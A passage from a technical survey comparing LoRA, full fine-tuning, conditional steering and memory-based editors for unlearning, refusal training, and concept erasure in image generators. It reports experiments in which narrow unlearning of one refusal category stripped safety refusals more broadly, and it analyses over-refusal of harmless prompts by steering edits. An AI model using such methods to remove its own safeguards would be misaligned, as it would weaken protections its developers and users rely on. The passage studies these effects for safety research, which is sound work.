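### Two predictions about rank

A low-rank patch might do more damage than full fine-tuning because it has too few directions to treat target and kept inputs differently. It might also do less, because its low rank limits how much else it can change. *BLADE* (2026) uses LoRA in its unlearning method for the second reason, arguing that low rank prevents "catastrophic weight drift" even under strong pressure to forget.

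Neither prediction follows from the mathematics. The span condition implies that if no exact rank-one edit to a matrix pushes every target input along one refusal direction, no exact higher-rank edit does either. Low rank also doesn't guarantee limited effects, because it restricts how many directions a patch uses, but not which ones or how strongly. A rank-one patch can change nearly every answer if nearly all activations share its input direction.

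*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues in more detail that LoRA limits collateral damage. It describes LoRA training as projecting each step onto a low-rank subspace, which leaves directions outside that subspace, and the unrelated abilities they may encode, largely untouched. But matrices of rank at most r don't form a subspace, because the sum of two can have a higher rank. Although the patch's current factors restrict its next step, they change during training, and nothing in the method steers them away from abilities the developer wants to keep.

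More collateral damage from LoRA when both methods remove the same amount is the only result that could indicate that low rank is too simple, because full fine-tuning can make every change that a LoRA patch can.

### Learning and forgetting in ordinary fine-tuning

The early comparisons concern new skills, not safety. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tuned the learning rate for each and measured forgetting by the average score on three commonsense and science benchmarks.

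After training on 20 billion tokens of Python code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3% of a set of programming problems and the rank-256 LoRA model solved 22.4%. Their average scores on the kept abilities were 54.5% and 61.7%, respectively. LoRA forgot less but also learned less, so Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting throughout training. On code, LoRA forgot less at the same level of programming ability. When the training data was programming questions and answers, rank-256 LoRA matched the best score of full fine-tuning (49.8% against 49.7%) and still forgot less.

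The results were different for mathematics. When the training data were mathematical web pages, full fine-tuning scored 29.3% on school mathematics problems and LoRA only 20.3%, with almost the same forgetting. When the data were questions and answers, full fine-tuning had a slightly better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues therefore hesitate to conclude that the two methods differ fundamentally in this trade-off.

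In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods at equal accuracy on the new task. LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but with a high learning rate it caused more. They trace this forgetting to "intruder dimensions". Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces σuvᵀ, where σ is a singular value and u and v are singular vectors. An intruder dimension is a piece of the fine-tuned matrix whose singular vector resembles none of those in the original matrix. LoRA created many strong intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning created almost none.

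To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they shrank the strongest one in each matrix:

W → W + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

The factor λ scales the intruder, leaving it unchanged at λ = 1 and removing it at λ = 0. In a rank-256 patch that taught Llama 2 7B mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking an original component of similar strength increased forgetting instead. The correction to each matrix has rank one, so the patch and correction together form an edit of rank at most 257 that does much less damage than the one training produced.

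Intruders became rarer at very high ranks, and a rank-2,048 patch for mathematics had none. Low rank may therefore cause some damage itself, by concentrating the change in a few strong new directions. The damage also built up when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained a small language model on six tasks in turn, merging each patch into the weights before training the next. The model lost earlier skills faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks.

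*Least but not Last* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which components of a matrix a low-rank update trains. On one dataset, full fine-tuning, ordinary LoRA and the best of these variants all reached about 93% to 94% accuracy, but their forgetting scores were 5.3, 6.6 and 2.1 respectively. The choice of components therefore mattered at least as much there as the limit on rank. On another dataset, ordinary LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning (0.4 against 2.7) and learned the task better, so neither of the two consistently forgot less.

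### Learning rate, training time and patch size

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at a learning rate that suits only one of them can reverse the result. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A study that used full fine-tuning's best rate for both would probably change the LoRA model too little, making LoRA look less effective and less damaging than it is.

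At their best learning rates, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning learned equally well from the instruction and reasoning datasets, while low-rank LoRA did worse once the patch ran out of capacity. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score for each attempt, even rank-one LoRA matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines explains that the scores supply little information compared with what the patch can hold. It estimates roughly that training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each supplies about 320,000 bits if each attempt is marked only right or wrong, while a rank-one patch for Llama 3.1 8B has about three million adjustable numbers. Teaching a model to refuse may also need little capacity, since refusals are alike.

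These experiments measured how well models learned, not what they forgot. Large training batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank, probably because LoRA trains a product of two matrices. Switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA therefore changes the course of training as well as the form of the edit.

Training time also affects collateral damage. When *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested unlearning on Qwen3.5-27B, most of the forgetting came in the first two or three of five epochs (passes through the data). Gradient ascent, which makes the unwanted text less likely, meanwhile lowered the score for nearby knowledge from about 0.92 to 0.74. Two forms of edit could therefore appear to differ greatly in damage only because their training stopped at different points.

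A low-rank patch can still destroy a model's utility. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports results for rank-32 patches meant to make Llama 2 7B forget facts about invented authors. Six methods kept the model's utility at its original level of about 0.63, but the model still gave the supposedly forgotten answers an average probability of at least 0.89. Gradient ascent with a different initialisation of the patch reduced both that probability and the model's utility to zero. The other six patches removed very little, so their high utility doesn't show that low rank limits collateral damage.

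Directly limiting how a patch changes the weights seems to help more than its low rank does. In two papers, such limits reduced the damage without changing the patch's form. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) stabilises an unlearning method by bounding the weights, which otherwise grow out of control. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA substantially reduced performance on earlier tasks. Penalising changes to the weights those tasks rely on recovered roughly four percentage points.

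### Whether safety training must cost reasoning ability

Training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at reasoning, an effect known as the safety tax. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether LoRA avoids it. They trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or rank-one patches in the feed-forward blocks. They measured safety on two sets of harmful requests, and reasoning on mathematics, science and programming.

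LoRA patches and full fine-tuning made the models about equally safe. Full fine-tuning lowered reasoning scores, while the LoRA models stayed close to the originals, with slight drops in a few cases, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming scores. So refusal training needn't reduce reasoning ability much, and a very simple form of edit was enough to avoid most of the loss. These tests wouldn't detect whether the models refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous.

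The result is weaker evidence about full fine-tuning, because the comparison includes only one series of checkpoints for each form, and full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate might also have kept the reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs and LoRA for ten, but this matters less because Xue and Mirzasoleiman compare checkpoints from every epoch. The results also depended on where the patch was applied. Patching only the middle layers worked better than patching only early or late ones, and for programming, patching one of the three matrices in each block worked better than patching all three.

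Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory based on linear regression. A model that has learned a base task trains on a new one whose inputs use perpendicular directions. The new data also contain weak noise along the base task's directions. This noise doesn't help to predict the new answers, so full fine-tuning eventually sets the weights along those directions to zero and forgets the base task. A patch with exactly the rank that the new task requires has no capacity left over to do this. If its rank is Δ higher than necessary, the loss on the base task is at most about

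C · Δ / D

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero, and D measures how evenly the base task uses its directions (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest). For D = 100 and three surplus ranks, the bound is 3% of C.

In this theory, full fine-tuning could also learn the new task without damaging the base task if training stopped earlier. Gradient descent adjusts the weights along each direction at a speed proportional to the squared strength of the data in that direction. If the new task's signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, the base task's weights decay 10,000 times more slowly than the new weights approach their targets. By the time the error in the new weights has fallen by a factor of about 20,000, the base weights have shrunk by only 0.1%.

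The theory predicts that LoRA works less well when the ability to be kept uses few directions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where they wanted to keep instruction-following. They suggest that instruction-following uses fewer directions than reasoning. But this model is also much smaller and isn't a reasoning model, and those differences could also explain the result.

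### Unlearning and safety studies that vary the rank

The most direct test would compare LoRA patches of several ranks with full fine-tuning, tune the learning rate for each condition, and measure the damage when all of them remove the same amount. None of the studies here does all of this, and few vary the rank while reporting both removal and kept abilities. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (March 2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, left the effect of rank on quality to future work.

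Liu and colleagues varied the LoRA rank in LUNE, which removes facts by training on false answers, such as "The capital of France is Lyon". *Recover-to-Forget* (2025) varies it in a method that uses LoRA to estimate the full model's unlearning direction. Xue and Mirzasoleiman varied it for refusals on their largest model. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ranks while teaching Qwen3.5-0.8B spatial reasoning, which isn't a safety edit, and tested whether the model could still compare distances, a neighbouring skill.

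| Study | Ranks | Target behaviour | Kept ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2 to 32 | Removal improves up to about rank 16, then levels off | Improves up to about rank 16, then levels off |
| *Recover-to-Forget* | 2 to 16 | Removal improves with rank | Almost flat on two datasets, falls a little on two |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 1 and higher | Rank 1 about as safe as full fine-tuning | Rank 1 has the best trade-off in mathematics, near-best in science |
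| Yang and colleagues | 1 and 16 | 98.8% and 94.5% on one of the new tasks | 0% to 2% at both ranks, from over 90% |

The four results don't show a consistent direction. In LUNE, patches of rank 2 and 4 removed less and also preserved slightly less, as we would expect if very low ranks were too weak. In *Recover-to-Forget*, retained abilities got slightly worse on two datasets as removal improved, but the amount of removal wasn't matched, so we can't tell whether the higher rank or the stronger removal caused the damage.

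The LUNE study also contains a near-comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues report results for full and LoRA versions of an older unlearning method that trains on negative examples. On a dataset of invented family relations, the full version kept 92.2% of general performance and the LoRA version 91.1%. LUNE, also a LoRA method, kept 95.1%, so the two LoRA methods differed more than the two versions of the older method did. Liu and colleagues attribute LUNE's result to the choice of layers and rank, early stopping and more varied training examples.

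The spatial-reasoning patches are the clearest evidence that low rank doesn't protect a model's other skills. A rank-one patch, with only 0.09% as many parameters as the model, made it nearly perfect at both new tasks but almost eliminated its ability to compare distances. The patched models applied the worked-solution template from one of the new tasks to distance questions, and even to questions about prices and weights. A model with an earlier patch, trained on only one of the two spatial tasks, also used the wrong template on the other task and scored 12 out of 200. Adding that task to the training data raised the score to about 190, with the rank still at 16. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether adding distance questions would have protected that skill too.

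### Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

A low-rank patch could be highly selective if safety depended on a few directions in the weights that other abilities didn't use. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They calculated how alignment training had changed each model's weights and used singular value decomposition to find the strongest directions of that change. Then they fully fine-tuned the aligned models on harmful answers or on mathematics, and kept only the part of each new weight change that lay in those directions.

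The strongest alignment directions tended to account for more of the effect than random ones, for both harmfulness and mathematics. When 20% of the training data were harmful and the rest mathematics, removing those directions lowered both harmfulness and mathematical ability. The weight changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from useful training than with those from alignment. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is highly entangled with general learning.

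The detailed results are less uniform than this conclusion implies. In Llama 2 7B, harmful training raised a harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale of 1 to 5, and mathematics training raised accuracy from 20% to 30%. Keeping only the strongest half of the alignment directions gave a harmfulness score of 2.61 and an accuracy of 26%, while keeping a random half gave 2.09 and 25%. The choice of directions therefore affected harmfulness much more than mathematics, which suggests that the entanglement in this model is only partial.

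Ponkshe and colleagues' projection also filters weight changes only by their output directions, not by which inputs trigger them. Even if harmful and useful changes share the same output directions, an edit that responds mainly to harmful requests might preserve mathematical ability. This may be why Xue and Mirzasoleiman could add refusals with rank-one patches and little loss of reasoning ability. Ponkshe and colleagues didn't train LoRA patches, so their study doesn't test whether low-rank training finds more selective changes.

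They also found that activations from harmful and mathematical prompts overlap, often as much as activations from two sets of harmful prompts. A conditional edit might still separate the harmful prompts from the mathematical ones, as in the worked example with the poisoner and the nurse.

### Unlearning one kind of refusal

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues tried to make models stop refusing one category of request while still refusing others (*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, November 2025). A developer might want this for a cybersecurity assistant. They either trained a model to make its own refusals less likely or fine-tuned it on compliant answers. They used LoRA for most runs, choosing among ranks 128, 256 and 512, and stopped training before accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell by 3%.

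Unlearning refusals in one category often reduced refusals in others. Using LoRA to unlearn refusals of cybersecurity requests in Mistral 7B lowered the refusal rate for those requests from 67% to 6%, but it also lowered the rate for a separate category called "safety" from 94% to 64%. Unlearning safety refusals reduced other refusals even more: the target rate fell from 94% to 37%, while refusals of cybersecurity requests fell from 67% to 10% and refusals in a test of religious bias from 96.5% to 39.5%. MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point, so testing only on a general benchmark would have missed nearly all of this damage.

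The study switched to full fine-tuning for safety refusals in Qwen 2.5 7B because the LoRA-patched model refused by writing code instead of complying. Full fine-tuning cut safety refusals from 98% to 18%, and cybersecurity refusals fell from 93% to 13%. The spread to other categories of refusal therefore occurred with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but the study never compares them on the same model and category. LoRA's failure on Qwen also doesn't show that its rank was too low. The ranks were high, and LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, but the highest learning rate tried was 0.00005.

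Changing the training data made a large difference. Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from the other categories and some harmless examples as data to retain. The figures below are Mistral's refusal rates after LoRA fine-tuning on compliant answers to safety requests.

| Category | Original model | Without retained data | With retained data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94% | 26% | 28% |
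| Cybersecurity | 67% | 17% | 99% |
| Religious bias | 96.5% | 45% | 96% |
| Medical and legal | 46% | 30% | 53% |
| Privacy | 28% | 17% | 43% |

Removal was almost the same in both runs, so their damage can be compared almost directly. A LoRA patch could evidently separate safety refusals from the others, but training produced such a patch only when the data included examples of what to keep. The separation wasn't exact, since the model refused more cybersecurity and privacy requests than it originally had. These examples helped less with the other unlearning method. Refusals in the bias test recovered only to 56.5% in Mistral, and to 70% in the fully fine-tuned Qwen model, which had originally refused all of those requests.

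## Edits that act only on some inputs

The LoRA patches that removed one kind of refusal and kept the others had to learn from examples which requests to leave alone. A developer can instead build a test into the edit so that it acts only on inputs that pass. If collateral damage comes from applying the same change to every input, such an edit should cause less of it for the same amount of removal.

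### A refusal vector behind a detector

The conditional edit described earlier, h → h + g(h)av, adds the refusal vector v only when g(h) = 1. In conditional activation steering (CAST), Lee and colleagues set g(h) by comparing a threshold with the similarity between h and its projection onto a second vector c, which works out as

s(h) = |cᵀh| / (‖c‖‖h‖)

In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply a nonlinear function to the projection. They search over training prompts to select the layer, the threshold, and whether prompts with similarities above or below that threshold are classified as harmful. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, they selected layer 7 and a threshold of 0.048, and classified prompts below the threshold as harmful.

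Suppose someone asks this model for a story that romanticises suicide, and the similarity at layer 7 is 0.03. This is below 0.048, so g = 1, and the edit adds the refusal vector for every token of the answer. Suppose someone else asks for two countries that use the euro, and the similarity is 0.06 (both similarities are invented). Then g = 0, and the edit changes neither the activations nor the answer. The test runs only once, on the prompt, so it can't catch an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

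Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The models refused 46% to 99% of the harmless prompts with the plain vector, but only 2% to 7% with the conditional vector, close to the rates of the unedited models. The conditional vector usually led to slightly fewer refusals of harmful prompts than the plain one. Hermes 2 Pro, for example, refused 19% of harmful prompts before any edit, 98% with the plain vector and 83% with the conditional one. On Qwen 1.5 32B, however, the conditional vector did better on both kinds of prompt. The model refused 87% of harmful and 3% of harmless prompts with it, compared with 84% and 81% with the plain vector.

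These figures give a rough estimate of the detector's error rates. If it fires independently of whether the unedited model would have refused, it must have fired on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones in Hermes 2 Pro. But the harmless prompts were easy to tell apart from harmful ones, because few ordinary instructions resemble a harmful request. When Lee and colleagues restricted models to a single topic, the restriction worked better for topics that were further in meaning from the others, such as hate speech, than for closer ones, such as legal opinions.

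### A learned map that is nearly zero on harmless inputs

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the on-off test with a matrix Δ learned from examples:

h → h + λΔh

One method learns a matrix Δ that maps a prompt's activation h close to zero if the prompt is harmless and close to a refusal vector r if it is harmful. It restricts Δ to directions that harmless activations hardly use, as AlphaEdit does for protected facts, and then fits Δ to the harmful examples by least squares.

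Since every harmful example has the same target r, AlphaSteer's formula always gives a matrix of the form Δ = rwᵀ. The edit therefore adds λ(wᵀh)r, which is the refusal vector r scaled by an amount that depends on the input. If wᵀh is 0.9 for the poisoner's question and 0.02 for a question about train times, the edit adds 45 times as much of r for the poisoner's question. Because it has no threshold, AlphaSteer is a rank-one linear edit at each layer, not a conditional edit in the strict sense.

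Sheng and colleagues compared it with CAST and with adding r to every prompt. They measured the share of jailbreak attempts that failed, the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Edit | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe questions answered | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 21% | 97% | 96% |
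| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain vector | 100% | 72% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CAST | 67% | 94% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain vector | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | CAST | 73% | 76% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 98% | 79% | 79% |

AlphaSteer blocked almost as many jailbreaks as the plain vector and did very little measured damage. A weaker plain vector might also have blocked 97% with less damage than the table shows, but probably not as little as AlphaSteer did. So the constant shift seems to have been too simple here, while a rank-one linear edit was enough. The result also counts against Sun and colleagues' conclusion, based on editing a single layer, that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour.

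CAST scored zero in mathematics on all three models that Sheng and colleagues tested. They attribute this to its detector classifying mathematics problems as malicious. The same detector let most safe XSTest questions through, so a low false-alarm rate on one kind of harmless input doesn't guarantee a low rate on another.

### Comparisons at equal removal and equal damage

The best test of false refusals uses harmless prompts that are close to the harmful ones. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50 prompts per model that the model had answered harmfully. For each prompt, it adds 19 generated harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless neighbours. Half of the neighbours keep the structure of the request but ask for something innocent, and the other half reuse its dangerous words in an innocent question. The methods compared include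 AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of its edit to how harmful the prompt appears.

| Model | Edit | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours refused | Change in MMLU score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 31% | 3% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain vector | 88% | 52% | −6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdaSteer | 89% | 35% | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 88% | 26% | −2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 82% | 29% | −0.1 |
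| Gemma 3 4B | None | 18% | 1% | – |
| Gemma 3 4B | Plain vector | 87% | 72% | −17.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | AdaSteer | 88% | 13% | −4.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | AlphaSteer | 66% | 5% | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | CAST | 59% | 23% | −0.5 |

On Llama, the plain vector, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer removed almost exactly the same amount, and varying the edit's strength with the input at best halved the false refusals. On Gemma, AdaSteer cut false refusals by more than four fifths while removing the same amount as the plain vector. This is good evidence that part of the damage from a constant vector comes from its form. But Llama with AlphaSteer still refused a quarter of the harmless neighbours, compared with 3% before the edit.

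General benchmarks would have been a poor guide to false refusals. CAST left Llama's MMLU score almost unchanged but raised its false refusal rate by 26 points. With AlphaSteer, Gemma answered nearly all the harmless neighbours, but its MMLU score fell by ten points. The false refusals also had different causes. Llama's false refusals under AlphaSteer were mostly of neighbours with the same structure as the harmful request, while Gemma under CAST was more likely to refuse those with the same words.

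Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, hold damage equal instead. They put a soft gate in front of an existing steering edit T:

h → (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

Here g(h) is the probability that the text is toxic, according to a logistic classifier at that layer. The gate applies to each token separately, and training it takes only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. The table shows how toxic the models' text remained with each edit limited to lowering MMLU by at most 3% and raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5%.

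| Edit | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Plain vector | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Same vector with soft gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

The gate improved the vector on every model. The vector's direction is the same with and without the gate, so a better direction can't explain the gain. The other input-dependent edits did worse than the plain vector in three of six cases, so adding an input test doesn't guarantee a better edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of its classifiers and falls back to ordinary steering when these are uninformative. Wikipedia and MMLU are also far from toxic text, so the limits on damage don't cover non-toxic text that closely resembles it.

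Other methods change where the test applies. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) adds ReLU(dᵀ(h − μ))d, where d is the refusal direction and μ is the average activation on neutral inputs. This term is zero whenever h − μ points away from refusal, much like the gated unit in the worked example. *GAPS* (2026) selects which individual neurons to steer at each step, and lowered the toxicity of Gemma 3 from 6.52% to 0.48% at a matched loss of capability. Most of that gain came from checking whether a neuron's current value looked toxic, rather than from choosing in advance which neurons carry the concept.

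An edit can also vary its direction with the input. *Curveball Steering* (2026) divided activations from one behaviour dataset into clusters and found that each cluster had a different best steering direction, and that a single global vector matched none of them. This gives reason to expect nonlinear steering to do better, but it doesn't measure collateral damage. At matched topic similarity, the autoencoder edits of Simai and colleagues had only a modest advantage over linear ones.

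### What the detector's error rates mean in use

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are harmful. Its detector fires on 95% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. For simplicity, assume that the model refuses exactly when the edit adds the vector.

| Edit | Harmful refused | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 9,900 |
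| Vector on every prompt | 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 0 |
| Vector behind the detector | 95 | 5 | 198 | 9,702 |

The detector saves 9,702 harmless prompts from refusal and misses five harmful ones. Of the 293 prompts still refused, 198, or about two thirds, are harmless. Most refusals would be correct only if the false-alarm rate fell below 0.96%. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, the same detector would produce 4,750 correct refusals and 100 false ones, so a balanced benchmark greatly overstates how precise it would be in use.

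The share of harmful prompts also affects where the threshold should be. The expected cost is lowest if the edit acts only when

p(h | harmful) / p(h | harmless) > 99 × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss)

where 99 is the number of harmless prompts for each harmful one. If the two errors are equally bad, the activation has to be 99 times as likely under "harmful" as under "harmless". Acting whenever "harmful" is merely the more likely of the two makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad. Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and *GAPS* assumes that the wanted and unwanted concepts are equally likely, though it suggests a more conservative setting where most use is benign.

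False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose 200 of the harmless prompts come from people like the nurse, and the detector fires on half of them. Those prompts account for 100 of the 198 false refusals, so the false refusal rate is 50% for these users and only about 1% for everyone else, even though the average is 2%.

With a conditional edit, harmless prompts are therefore affected only when the detector wrongly flags them, and removal is incomplete when it misses harmful ones. The edit can't eliminate entanglement, because moving the detector's threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other where harmful and harmless prompts produce nearly the same activation. When the detector fires, the vector also keeps its usual side effects, which Yang and colleagues found generally grow with its effect on the target. Changing what the edit does when it acts can make false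 alarms less harmful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model beyond a flat refusal towards a constructive alternative, which would at least give the nurse something useful.

### Memories that apply one stored edit at a time

Some methods for correcting facts give every edit its own test. They leave the original weights alone, store the edits in a separate memory and apply one only when the input matches it. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, attach such a memory to one layer. Each entry has a key kᵢ, computed from the layer's activations on the last tokens of the prompt being corrected and scaled to length one, and a trained value vᵢ. For a new prompt, the method computes a query q in the same way, moves it slightly towards the keys it most resembles, and finds the best match. If h is the layer's output at the last prompt token, the rule is

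h → h + vᵢ if kᵢᵀq > c, and h → h otherwise

In the method's basic version, each stored edit is a constant vector with its own detector. Fang and colleagues made 50,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B using ZsRE, a set of factual questions. The scores for giving the new answer, giving it when the question was paraphrased, and leaving unrelated answers unchanged all stayed above 0.89. AlphaEdit's combined score on the same test fell from 0.82 after 2,000 edits to 0.08 after 10,000. Every thousand edits add about four million numbers to the memory, so 50,000 edits increase the model's size by roughly 2.5%.

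The paraphrase score mostly reflects how often the detector misses, and the score for unrelated answers mostly reflects how often it raises false alarms. An older editor, GRACE, matches activations by plain distance. After 1,000 edits, it left every unrelated answer unchanged but gave the new answer to only 5% of paraphrases. Fang and colleagues found that comparing only the directions of activations raised their method's paraphrase score from 0.07 to 0.33, and that moving the query towards similar keys raised it to 0.93. They take a single small step because repeating it would make even unrelated queries converge to a point determined by the stored keys. They prove this for the standard version of the update.

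Performance was worse on WikiBigEdit, where the questions whose answers should stay the same share subjects and relations with the edited facts. The locality score was 0.63 to 0.68 after 500 to 3,000 edits, still higher than AlphaEdit's 0.17 to 0.27. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the prompts' more complicated wording, but closely related questions would also be hard to separate by a single similarity score.

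Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR*, store edits in trained copies of a weight matrix. For an activation a, they measure how much a copy W′ would change the output of the original matrix W:

‖a(W′ − W)‖

If no copy's score exceeds a threshold, the model uses W, so its output is exactly the same as before editing. Training raises this score on edited prompts and lowers it on unrelated ones. The method also monitors which edits fail, deletes the copy with the highest error rate and trains a replacement on the failed examples. Wang and colleagues report a 15% to 20% improvement in overall editing performance over earlier methods, in tests of up to 1,000 edits.

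### Benchmarks with nothing to leave alone

In August 2026, Singh found that popular benchmarks can make the scope decision, whether a stored edit applies, look irrelevant. Singh built a memory-based editor called INLAY that could recite the stored answer, reason from retrieved text or ignore the memory, and ran all three actions on each of 1,689 questions from three datasets. Ignoring the memory was never the only action that worked. Singh then compared a perfect router, which always picks an action that works if there is one, with a fixed rule that recites where possible and otherwise reasons from the text. Both answered 78.74% of the questions correctly, and they tied in all nine combinations of dataset and input format.

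Singh had earlier trained a router to estimate how reliable each match was, and it gained 15.9 percentage points in two of the nine combinations (p = 0.0019). The gain came mostly from switching off badly calibrated tests that had been doing harm, not from telling individual questions apart well. The fixed rule matched the router without any training.

This happens because every question is about an edited fact, and only the new answer counts as correct. There are no kept inputs, so false alarms can't occur. Similarly, if the chatbot's detector were judged only on the 100 harmful prompts, adding the vector to every prompt would score 100 and the detector would score 95. To supply the missing cases, Singh deleted the relevant edit from memory for about half of the questions. Ignoring the memory was then the only correct action for 52 of the 1,689 questions, and the perfect router beat the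 fixed rule by 4.2 points. Singh notes that deleting an edit is only a stand-in for the unrelated questions real users would ask.

Singh's claim that current benchmarks cannot measure this decision at all is too strong. CounterFact, one of the three datasets, includes questions about neighbouring facts, and INLAY scores about 0.82 in Singh's own tables for leaving those facts alone. Harder cases are scarcer, but RippleEdits includes questions about other facts about the same subject, which an edit should also leave alone. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.37 on preserving these facts without editing and only 0.17 with INLAY. In a separate test, adding a check that the question concerns the stored relation, not just the stored subject, reduced how often the edit wrongly fired from 97% to 67%.

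## Removing concepts from image generators

Developers edit image generators to remove a copyrighted character, an artist's style or nudity while keeping everything else the model can draw. Many of these edits have the same simple forms as edits to language models, and their side effects are easy to see. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows an edit meant to remove Sonic that also turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

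### How a prompt reaches the image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture over a few dozen steps. A text encoder first converts the prompt into one vector per token, and these vectors influence the picture through cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies every token's vector by a key matrix to get a key and by a value matrix to get a value. For each patch of the image, the layer compares the patch's vector with the keys to compute a weight for each token, then adds up the values using those weights. The keys therefore determine which parts of the picture the word "Snoopy" affects, and the values determine what it contributes to those parts.

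Most of the edits in this section change these two matrices or the vectors that come out of the cross-attention layers. The matrices are convenient to edit because the prompt's content has to pass through them and because they are linear, so a formula can redirect a single word. The text vectors also stay the same at every step, so one change to a matrix works throughout image generation.

### A closed-form edit and its spillover

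Unified Concept Editing (UCE), published in 2024, computes the new matrices directly from a formula. The developer chooses an anchor to replace the target, such as "dog" for "Snoopy", and lists some concepts to keep. Let t be the text vector of the target, a that of the anchor, and p₁, p₂ and so on those of the kept concepts. UCE replaces the matrix W with the W′ that minimises

‖W′t − Wa‖² + Σ ‖W′pᵢ − Wpᵢ‖²

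The first term makes the model treat "Snoopy" as "dog", and the second penalises changes to the kept concepts. Setting the gradient to zero gives W′N = Watᵀ + WΣpᵢpᵢᵀ, where N = ttᵀ + Σpᵢpᵢᵀ. The last sum equals N − ttᵀ, so

W′ = W + W(a − t)tᵀN⁻¹

This is a rank-one correction like ROME's, with N in place of the covariance of the keys. For several targets, the correction's rank is at most the number of targets. *SPEED* (2025) explains that implementations add a small multiple of the identity matrix to N so that it always has an inverse.

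The edit changes the output for any vector p by the intended change, W(a − t), multiplied by tᵀN⁻¹p. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove a lower limit on the damage to a kept concept p. If tᵀN⁻¹p is at least λ times tᵀN⁻¹t, the output for p moves at least λ times as far as the output for the target.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of the text vectors measures how cartoonish something is, and the second how doglike it is. Snoopy is (1, 1), Mickey Mouse is (1, 0) and a real dog is (0, 1). The developer wants to remove Snoopy and keep the other two. Snoopy's vector is the sum of theirs, so by the span condition no linear edit can change Snoopy and leave both of them alone. UCE finds the least-squares compromise, which makes two thirds of the intended change to Snoopy and one third to each of the others.

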